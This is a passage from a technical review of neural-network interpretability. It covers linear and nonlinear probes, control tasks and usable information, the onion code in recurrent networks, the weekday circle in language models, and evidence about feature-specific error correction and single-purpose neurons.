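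When the code is known, the linear programme described earlier requires no fitting. At d = 400, the failure point for the worst feature averages 10.5 active features in codes trained on the fourth power of the error, compared with 8.9 in random codes, so training improves how well a flat boundary can read the code. This method is not available for language models, where a gap of a few points between a linear probe and an MLP could be a fitting failure like those in these 80 networks.

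### ANDs that nobody trained

High probe scores can also mislead. Hänni and colleagues proved that a single layer of ReLU neurons with *random* weights makes the AND of every pair of its input features linearly readable, as long as few features are active and the layer is wide enough. The error shrinks roughly as 1/√d, where d is the layer's width.

For example, suppose four neurons have no bias, and each has a weight of +1 or −1 on each of features 1 and 2, so that together they cover the four combinations of signs. We can read "1 AND 2" by adding the outputs of the two neurons whose weights have matching signs, subtracting the outputs of the other two, and halving the result.

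| Active features | Signs +, + | Signs −, − | Signs +, − | Signs −, + | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A wide random layer contains many neurons of each type for every pair of features. Other active features add noise to each neuron, and averaging over many neurons removes most of it.

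A probe for "French AND about cooking" could therefore score well on a layer even if the network never uses that combination. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this may explain a puzzling report that probes can read arbitrary XORs of concepts from language models. An XOR is true when exactly one of two features is active. Like OR, it is a weighted sum of the two features and their AND, so if linear probes can read all three, a linear probe can also read the XOR.

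The same mechanism operates inside an MLP probe, whose hidden layer can compute ANDs and products of features that are linearly readable in its input. The MLP probe could have recovered colour in Othello-GPT this way. A probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights shows what score is possible without training the network. If a probe on the trained network scores no higher, its score is no evidence that training produced the feature.

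### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb. The network cannot have learned these tags, so a probe can only get them right by memorising each word's tag. Their measure, *selectivity*, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

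| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP gains 0.1 points on the real task and more than 20 on the random one, so its small advantage on the real task may come entirely from memorization. Shrinking its hidden layer barely lowers accuracy and makes it far more selective. Dropout, then the most popular way to regularize such probes, did not reliably make them more selective.

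Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Hewitt and Liang found that ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). One explanation is that the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer, which helps with both the probed task and the control task.

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) uses this idea to test for nonlinearity by subtracting the linear probe's selectivity from the MLP's. It interprets a negative difference as a sign that the MLP's extra capacity captures spurious correlations. For the first two probes in the table, the difference is −21.5. But nearly all of that comes from the random tags, so it measures the probes' capacity to memorise and provides little evidence about how ELMo represents parts of speech.

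*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task's random tags don't resemble language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The best model for such a task is one that only memorises. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the model got 74% on random tags, which by this standard made it the least selective of the probes compared, although another test in the same paper ranked it as the most selective. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead scores a probe by how compactly the labels can be encoded with it, and reports that the probe then doesn't need tuning to make it selective.

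A control also detects only the shortcut it imitates. Random tags can reveal that a probe has memorised words, but they would not detect an MLP that multiplies two readable features, because that rule also works on new inputs. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for a different shortcut. Its probes predict whether inserting a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning lets the model recover the answer. Earlier states succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by recognising a state's position. One control gives all states at the same position one random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis had a higher AUROC with the real labels than with the shuffled ones. The average gap was 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B and slightly larger, 0.284,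 in Llama 3.1 8B.

### Usable information

Control tasks try to separate what the probe does from what the activations contain. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, gave up that separation and made the decoder part of the definition. Choose a family V of allowed probes, each of which assigns probabilities to the possible labels y. The uncertainty that remains after reading the activation vector h is the lowest average surprise that any probe in the family achieves:

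H_V(y | h) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f(y | h).

Let H_V(y) be the same quantity for probes that receive no input. The *usable information* is

I_V(h → y) = H_V(y) − H_V(y | h),

measured in bits. If V contains every function, this is Shannon's mutual information. With a smaller family it is usually less. Encrypting a message, an example in *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), leaves all of its information in place but makes it unusable to a reader who cannot decrypt it.

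For a piece in Othello, with all four combinations of m and t equally likely, the colour carries one bit. The usable information about the colour is zero for linear probes, whose best strategy is to predict 50% every time, and one bit for MLPs. If a later layer computed ReLU(m + t) + ReLU(−m − t), a linear probe on that layer would get the full bit. The computation would have created usable information, which is impossible with Shannon information.

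This gives each of the two families of probes a number on a common scale, replacing the question of whether a network represents a feature linearly. It also allows for baselines. *Conditional probing* (2021) measures what a layer adds to a simpler baseline representation by comparing a probe given the baseline and the layer's activations with one given the baseline and zeros. For the captions in CLIP, the list of words would be a natural baseline.

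The definition lets the researcher choose the family of functions V. If V contains every function, two layers have the same score whenever each can be computed from the other, no matter how scrambled one of them is. If V contains only linear maps, information about which pieces are black and which are white looks nearly absent from Othello-GPT. The most relevant family would be the functions that the network's later layers can apply, but for most networks nobody knows what those are.

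It also assumes the best probe in the family, but an experiment has only the one that training found. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that researchers compute an estimate from a finite sample. Xu and colleagues prove that such estimates can be reliable, but a guarantee about sampling does not help if the optimiser stops at a poor probe. Even a perfect optimiser would find the probe with the least average surprise, which need not be the one that most often gets every feature right. This may be why the probes in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* did not copy the output layers, although they could have.

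## Evidence from language models and recurrent networks

A probe shows what an analyst can read from an activation vector. To learn how the network reads it, researchers have to change the vector and measure the effect on later computation. In one of the clearest results of this kind, small recurrent networks read one feature, subtracted it and then read the next.

### A network that stores order as size

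A recurrent network reads its input one token at a time and updates a single activation vector, its *state*, after each token. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to repeat lists of up to nine random tokens from a set of 30. After the last token, the state had to hold the whole list. The network then output the tokens in order, taking each output as its next input. Networks with d between 48 and 1,024 repeated at least 95% of lists perfectly.

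The researchers first guessed that each position in the list has its own subspace of the state. To test this, they learned a rotation of the state and assigned each rotated dimension to at most one position. They then swapped the dimensions for chosen positions between the states for two lists. If the guess was right, the network would output the first list with the tokens at those positions replaced by tokens from the second. They also tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens. Both interventions worked in large networks and failed in the smallest ones.

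| Intervention accuracy | d = 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the subspace of a position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Swap the subspaces of neighbouring pairs | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Replace a token at the scale of its position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The last row tests an idea that came from looking at the networks' *gates*, which control how much of each new token enters the state. In a small network, all the gates closed gradually and together, so each token entered with less weight than the one before. A simplified version of the resulting code is

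h = e(t₁) + 0.4 e(t₂) + 0.16 e(t₃) + …,

where e(t) is the direction for token t and is the same at every position. Csordás and colleagues call this an *onion* representation. The first token contributes most, so the output layer can identify it. When the network receives that token back as input, it subtracts the token's contribution, which leaves the second token as the largest. A factor below ½ ensures that each token outweighs all the later ones together.

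No fixed direction can read the later positions. For lists of three tokens, each either A or B, the state is s e(A) + (1.56 − s) e(B), where s is the total weight on A. All eight possible states therefore lie on one line. If the third token is A, s is 0.16, 0.56, 1.16 or 1.56. If it is B, s is 0, 0.4, 1 or 1.4. These two sets of values alternate along the line, so no single cut-off separates them. A fixed direction can read the first token, which is A exactly when s is at least 1.

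To change one token in a real network, the researchers added the difference between the new and old tokens' vectors, scaled for the position. They learned the token vectors and how the scale varies with position for each dimension of the state. This edit worked 87% of the time at d = 64. It worked only 21% of the time when they fixed the parameters that govern how the scale changes instead of learning them.

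This intervention also works in large networks that have separate subspaces, so its success alone does not identify the code. Csordás and colleagues suggest that it can imitate those networks because their gates also close in order, only more sharply. Networks trained on the same task without receiving their own outputs provide a better comparison. In these networks, at d = 64, swapping the subspaces of neighbouring pairs worked 95% of the time, compared with 41% for the onion intervention.

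Probes showed the same contrast. At d = 64, a linear probe recovered the list with 89% accuracy from networks trained without feedback, but with only 1% accuracy from networks trained with it. An MLP probe reached only 4% on the networks trained with feedback, although the network repeated 97% of lists from the same states. A probe that read and subtracted one token at a time also reached 97%. The linear and MLP probes therefore missed information that the states contained and the network used. The comparison suggests that the decoder available during training influences which code a network learns.

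If we count each combination of token and position as a feature, the state in the onion code is approximately a sum of fixed vectors. Linear representation therefore holds, but linear accessibility fails. The trained network reads its features jointly, at least on this task, using a decoder that resembles matching pursuit, a form of sparse search.

However, joint reading is unusually easy in this task. The task requires the tokens one at a time, in a known order, and at each step the network has to distinguish only 30 directions instead of 270 combinations of token and position. Csordás and colleagues note that tokens stored in an onion code cannot be read in an arbitrary order. They suspect that transformers could learn something similar but did not test it.

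### The weekday circle

Results from language models challenge the idea of one direction per feature in a different way. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need several dimensions. They call such a feature *irreducible* if no rotation and shift splits it into statistically independent parts or into parts that are never active together. They grouped similar sparse-autoencoder directions in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B and found planes in which the days of the week and the months each form a circle in calendar order.

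To find out whether models use these circles, the researchers gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday questions correctly and Llama answered 29. On similar questions about months, Mistral answered 125 of 144 correctly and Llama answered 143. The researchers then trained a linear probe to map the activation vector for the starting day to a point on a circle. They moved that point to a different day and replaced the part of the vector outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation vector.

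The circle matters causally, but a simple decoder can read it, since both of its coordinates are linear readouts. If the seven days are evenly spaced unit vectors, projecting onto Monday's vector gives 1 for Monday, 0.62 for its neighbours and less for the other days, so a threshold of 0.8 detects Monday. This works because only one day is active at a time. A linear estimate of whether the day is Monday does much worse, with an R² of only ⅓ if all days are equally common. The weekday circle is therefore another code in which a threshold readout succeeds at presence recovery while a linear readout does poorly at value recovery.

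Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Toy Models of Superposition*, replied in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the original statement of the linear representation hypothesis had combined two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly. Olah considers the second more important. It means that adding vectors combines features and scaling a vector changes a feature's intensity. A circle can satisfy both conditions, with each point on it defining a ray along which intensity varies. Engels and colleagues agree that their features are linear in this sense.

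The onion code fails the same test, because multiplying a token's vector by 0.4 moves the token to the next position instead of making it weaker.

Olah also considered requiring that a linear function can recover a feature's intensity up to some noise, but was unsure whether this belonged in the definition. The requirement is close to linear accessibility. In the reply, Olah therefore defends linear representation but leaves open how a network reads its features.

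#### Where the circle comes from and what it does

The networks of Prieto and colleagues represent the months as a circle that can be read out linearly. This circle arose without any calendar arithmetic, because neighbouring months tend to appear in the same texts. A circular shape alone is therefore no evidence that a network decodes the feature nonlinearly.

Decoding a feature does not show which computation the model performs. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model has a circular representation of months, but it adds six and eight to get fourteen and then maps fourteen to February, rather than moving around a circle of twelve. It does the addition with features that have periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit ordinary decimal numbers.

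This is compatible with the interventions of Engels and colleagues. Moving a point in the plane from one month to another changes the month that later layers receive, whatever arithmetic they then perform. The interventions show that the plane carries the information, but they are weaker evidence about how later layers decode it.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether the points between days on the circle are meaningful. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" shifts the activation vector towards Sunday, as if the circle encoded continuous time. Gupta and colleagues found the same kind of shift in Llama-3.1-8B, but it was at most 6.3°, whereas neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused similarly small shifts.

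They also used prompts that ask for an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation vector up to halfway along the arc to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it equally far along a direction outside the weekday plane made the predicted hour 1.8 hours earlier towards "early" and 1.1 hours later towards "late". When the prompt expressed uncertainty between two days, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation vector moved towards the centre of the circle instead of around it.

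When the researchers moved the activation vector steadily around the circle at layer 2, the model's output changed slowly near each day and quickly in between. One would expect this if later layers sort the vector into seven separate states, although the test does not identify the mechanism. Some of the stepped pattern came from the model's output scores for the weekday names, since the pattern weakened but did not disappear without them. Weekdays are discrete, so a continuous property such as colour might behave differently.

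### "All features" and "some features"

How much these cases matter depends on which version of the linear representation hypothesis is being tested. Lee and colleagues distinguish a *strong* version, in which all features are linear directions, from a *weak* one, in which some are. One genuine counterexample refutes the strong version, but the weak version is very hard to refute because its defenders can always reply that the feature in question is not one of the linear ones.

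They propose limiting each claim to one feature and splitting it into two parts. The *formation* claim is that a linear map, possibly with a constant, recovers the feature with acceptable error. The *use* claim is that intervening on that representation changes the output in the corresponding way.

The survey lists both the onion code and the weekday circle as counterexamples to the strong version. However, the weekday circle meets the survey's own definition of formation, because a linear map recovers its two coordinates and the largest of seven linear scores identifies the day. The third token in the onion code does not meet it, because comparing a linear score for A with one for B amounts to a single cut-off along the line of states.

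Some relations may have no simple linear form. Lee and colleagues describe experiments by Merullo and colleagues on GPT-J and OLMo 7B, in which a linear map worked from the representation of a country to that of its capital, but not from a company to its chief executive. Linear maps tended to work for pairs of words that often appear together in the training data. This is another reason to be cautious about surveys of common, easily named properties.

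### Perturbing a language model in many directions

Case studies cannot show how a language model reads features that nobody has tested. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, looked for a more general signature. According to theories of computation in superposition, a network must suppress cross-talk while preserving real feature signals, so it should respond more strongly to a perturbation along one feature's direction than to an equally large one along a mixture of several.

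They took the layer 2 activation vector for the last token of a short web text and rotated it towards a chosen direction, keeping its length constant. They then ran the remaining layers and measured how far the activation vector at the second-to-last layer had moved. Small rotations barely move this later vector, a pattern called an *activation plateau*, but the effect grows rapidly with larger ones. For each pair of directions and various mixtures of the two, they recorded the rotation angle at which the median effect over 30 texts crossed a threshold.

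Their main candidates for feature directions were *contrastive directions*. Each is the difference between the average activation vectors for two matched sets of prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The 33 directions covered concepts such as gender, wealth and verb tense, as well as ten natural languages and nine programming languages. They tested the 318 pairs of directions whose cosine was below 0.1.

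#### The exponent p

The analysis assumes that the response to a push depends on

w₁|v₁|ᵖ + w₂|v₂|ᵖ,

where v₁ and v₂ are the amounts of the push along the two directions and the weights allow for different sensitivities. Scale the directions so that a push of size 1 along either one reaches the threshold. An even mixture of size r has r/√2 along each direction, so it reaches the threshold when 2(r/√2)ᵖ = 1, which gives

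r = 2^(1/2 − 1/p).

If p = 2, the mixture must be the same size as a pure push. If p = 3, it must be 12% larger. As p goes to infinity, the required increase approaches 41%, and each direction acts as if it had an independent threshold.

In Gemma-2-9B, the fitted exponents were as follows.

| Directions | Mean p | 95% interval | Median p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 |
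| Most active sparse-autoencoder directions | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 |
| Directions chosen for a large downstream effect | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 |
| Differences between unrelated texts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 |
| Principal components of activations | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 |

Differences between unrelated texts are the most demanding control, because the researchers built them the same way as the contrastive directions but without a shared concept. Contrastive directions also gave exponents above 2 in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. As the researchers rotated contrastive directions towards random ones, the median exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.

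#### Why p = 2 cannot single out the features

If p were 2, the response to a push v would depend on Σᵢ wᵢ(fᵢ · v)², where the fᵢ are the feature directions. This sum equals vᵀAv, where A = Σᵢ wᵢfᵢfᵢᵀ. Since A is a d × d matrix, it has at most d nonzero eigenvalues, however many features contribute.

If F unit feature directions cover the d dimensions evenly, the average of fᵢᵀAfᵢ over the features is the trace of A divided by d, which is also the average over random directions. The network can therefore be more sensitive to some features than to a typical random direction only if it is less sensitive to others. For the three arrows at 120° with equal weights, the sum of squares is 3/2 in every direction of the plane, so the response is the same along an arrow as along any other direction.

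The matrix A could favour features concentrated in a few dimensions, but it would then also favour their mixtures. An exponent above 2 avoids this limitation because a d × d matrix no longer determines the response.

#### How strong is the evidence?

The measured effect is consistent but small. At p = 2.3, an even mixture needs to be only about 5% larger than a pure push to have the same effect.

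A quadratic response could also produce a similar result for a particular pair of directions. If A contains a slightly negative cross-term between them, an even mixture also needs to be larger, and the resulting curve is hard to distinguish from one with p = 2.3. Reversing one direction would distinguish the two cases, because the fitted exponent would drop below 2 if the response were quadratic, but the experiment used only mixtures with positive amounts of both directions. Negative cross-terms could explain the median only if they occurred in most pairs, and there is no obvious reason to expect that.

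The true effect may be larger than the measured one, because contrastive directions are estimates of features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this on a toy network that removes noise from its input, with 1,024 neurons and 4, 8 or 16 times as many features. Its true feature directions gave exponents of 3 to 3.4. Directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones gave exponents of 2.3 to 2.6, similar to those of the language models.

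This shows that the method can detect error correction where it exists. It is weaker evidence about the numbers, because the toy network's weights are random except for two fitted scales, its activation function is unusual, and each feature has its own input coordinate, so features overlap only inside the network.

Plateaus also have explanations that do not involve correcting cross-talk. Training might make a network generally robust to small disturbances. Alternatively, typical activation vectors might lie on a lower-dimensional curved surface, and later layers might move vectors that are slightly off the surface back onto it. Features would then not need fixed directions across the space. Contrastive and random directions would still differ, but for a different reason.

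A high exponent p is also not enough to identify a feature. In preliminary experiments, a search for the directions with the highest p found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

The result suggests that later layers apply some nonlinearity that favours particular directions. It does not show whether those layers treat each feature separately. A separate threshold for each feature could suppress mixtures, but so could a joint decoder that looks for a sparse explanation.

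### What single-purpose neurons read

Neurons offer a more direct view of the network's own decoders, because each one reads the activation vector with fixed weights. In many current language models, a neuron takes two inner products with the vector, passes one through a nonlinearity that acts as a gate, and multiplies the result by the other. The neuron then adds one fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the *residual stream*, the running activation vector that successive layers read and update (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). If a neuron has a single job, its input weights are a simple decoder for whatever triggers it.

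*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that researchers, who long thought that few neurons were easy to interpret, had misread the early evidence for superposition. In the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, almost no neurons were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after architectural improvements that kept the model size and training data the same. Cammarata estimates that in language models, about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main function.

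*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to that essay, found that neurons are sparse and predictable, and can be described concisely. One test used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few groups of neurons. Keeping only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the selected groups raised the model's loss by just 2.9%.

That model may be unusually sparse. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep to limit the rise in loss to the same amount. The share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token grew about twentyfold. These models' predictions therefore depend on many neurons at once, even if each neuron has a simple description.

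#### One output, several inputs

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the token "John" in two unrelated contexts: text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

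This evidence concerns neurons' outputs and applies only partly to their inputs. The "John" neuron has a single function on the output side, but its input weights have to respond to at least two contexts. A later layer therefore cannot use this neuron to distinguish text about software from text about scripture.

Superposition would also remain in the residual stream if every neuron had a single purpose. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 neurons (14,336 in each of 32 layers) but only 4,096 residual stream dimensions, so the neurons' output vectors cannot all be orthogonal. A later neuron that reads one of these vectors along a fixed direction could pick up cross-talk from the others.

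The neuron studies do count against the idea that most neurons each help compute many unrelated features, as they do in the theoretical designs for computation in superposition. In the compressed-computation network trained on the fourth power of the error, each neuron helped compute 10 to 12 features. If most neurons in language models have one main function, those designs describe them poorly, although a neuron's main function could mask many rare or weak secondary ones.

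Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They tested this by moving outputs to other layers, which provides causal evidence that later layers respond consistently to a writing direction. This makes reading along a fixed direction more plausible, since reading a feature would not require a different rule for each layer that might have written it.

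Individual facts are more spread out, so making a model get one wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent related concepts. A network of simple readouts can therefore answer a question by combining many of them.

Simple decoders are not always the best ones for an analyst to use. In a companion study, selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained steering methods. The trained classifiers may detect harmful text better because they combine information that no single neuron collects, but this does not show that the network combines it in the same way.

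### An unrestricted decoder can find any algorithm

Interventions provide stronger evidence than probes, but they can also mislead if the analyst may use any decoder. Many interventions translate the activation vector into proposed variables, replace one variable with its value from another input, and translate the result back. If the network then gives the output that a proposed algorithm predicts, this counts as evidence that the network implements that algorithm. Csordás and colleagues note that any invertible function can serve as the translation.

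Sutter and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that with no restriction on the translation, an analyst can match almost any algorithm to almost any network, so passing the test means very little.

For example, suppose a layer only stores two input bits, x₁ and x₂, and later layers compute their XOR, which is 1 if exactly one bit is 1. An analyst wrongly proposes that the layer has already computed the XOR, and translates its activation vector into the pair (x₁ XOR x₂, x₁). This translation is invertible because those two values determine x₂.

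For example, the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 0) have XORs 0 and 1. The translation maps the first input to (0, 0). Replacing its XOR with the 1 from the second input gives (1, 0), which translates back to x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. The later layers compute the XOR of these bits and output 1, as the analyst's algorithm predicts. The test succeeds on every pair of inputs, even though the translation did the computation that the analyst attributes to the layer. A linear readout could not have produced this result, because no weighted sum of two bits equals their XOR.

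Restricting the translation to linear maps prevents this mistake, but an analyst who did so would have missed the onion code. Analysts need an independent reason for choosing a class of decoders. Csordás and colleagues had one, because they saw the gates closing gradually before they designed the onion intervention. They also showed that the intervention could fail, as it mostly did in the smallest networks trained without feedback.
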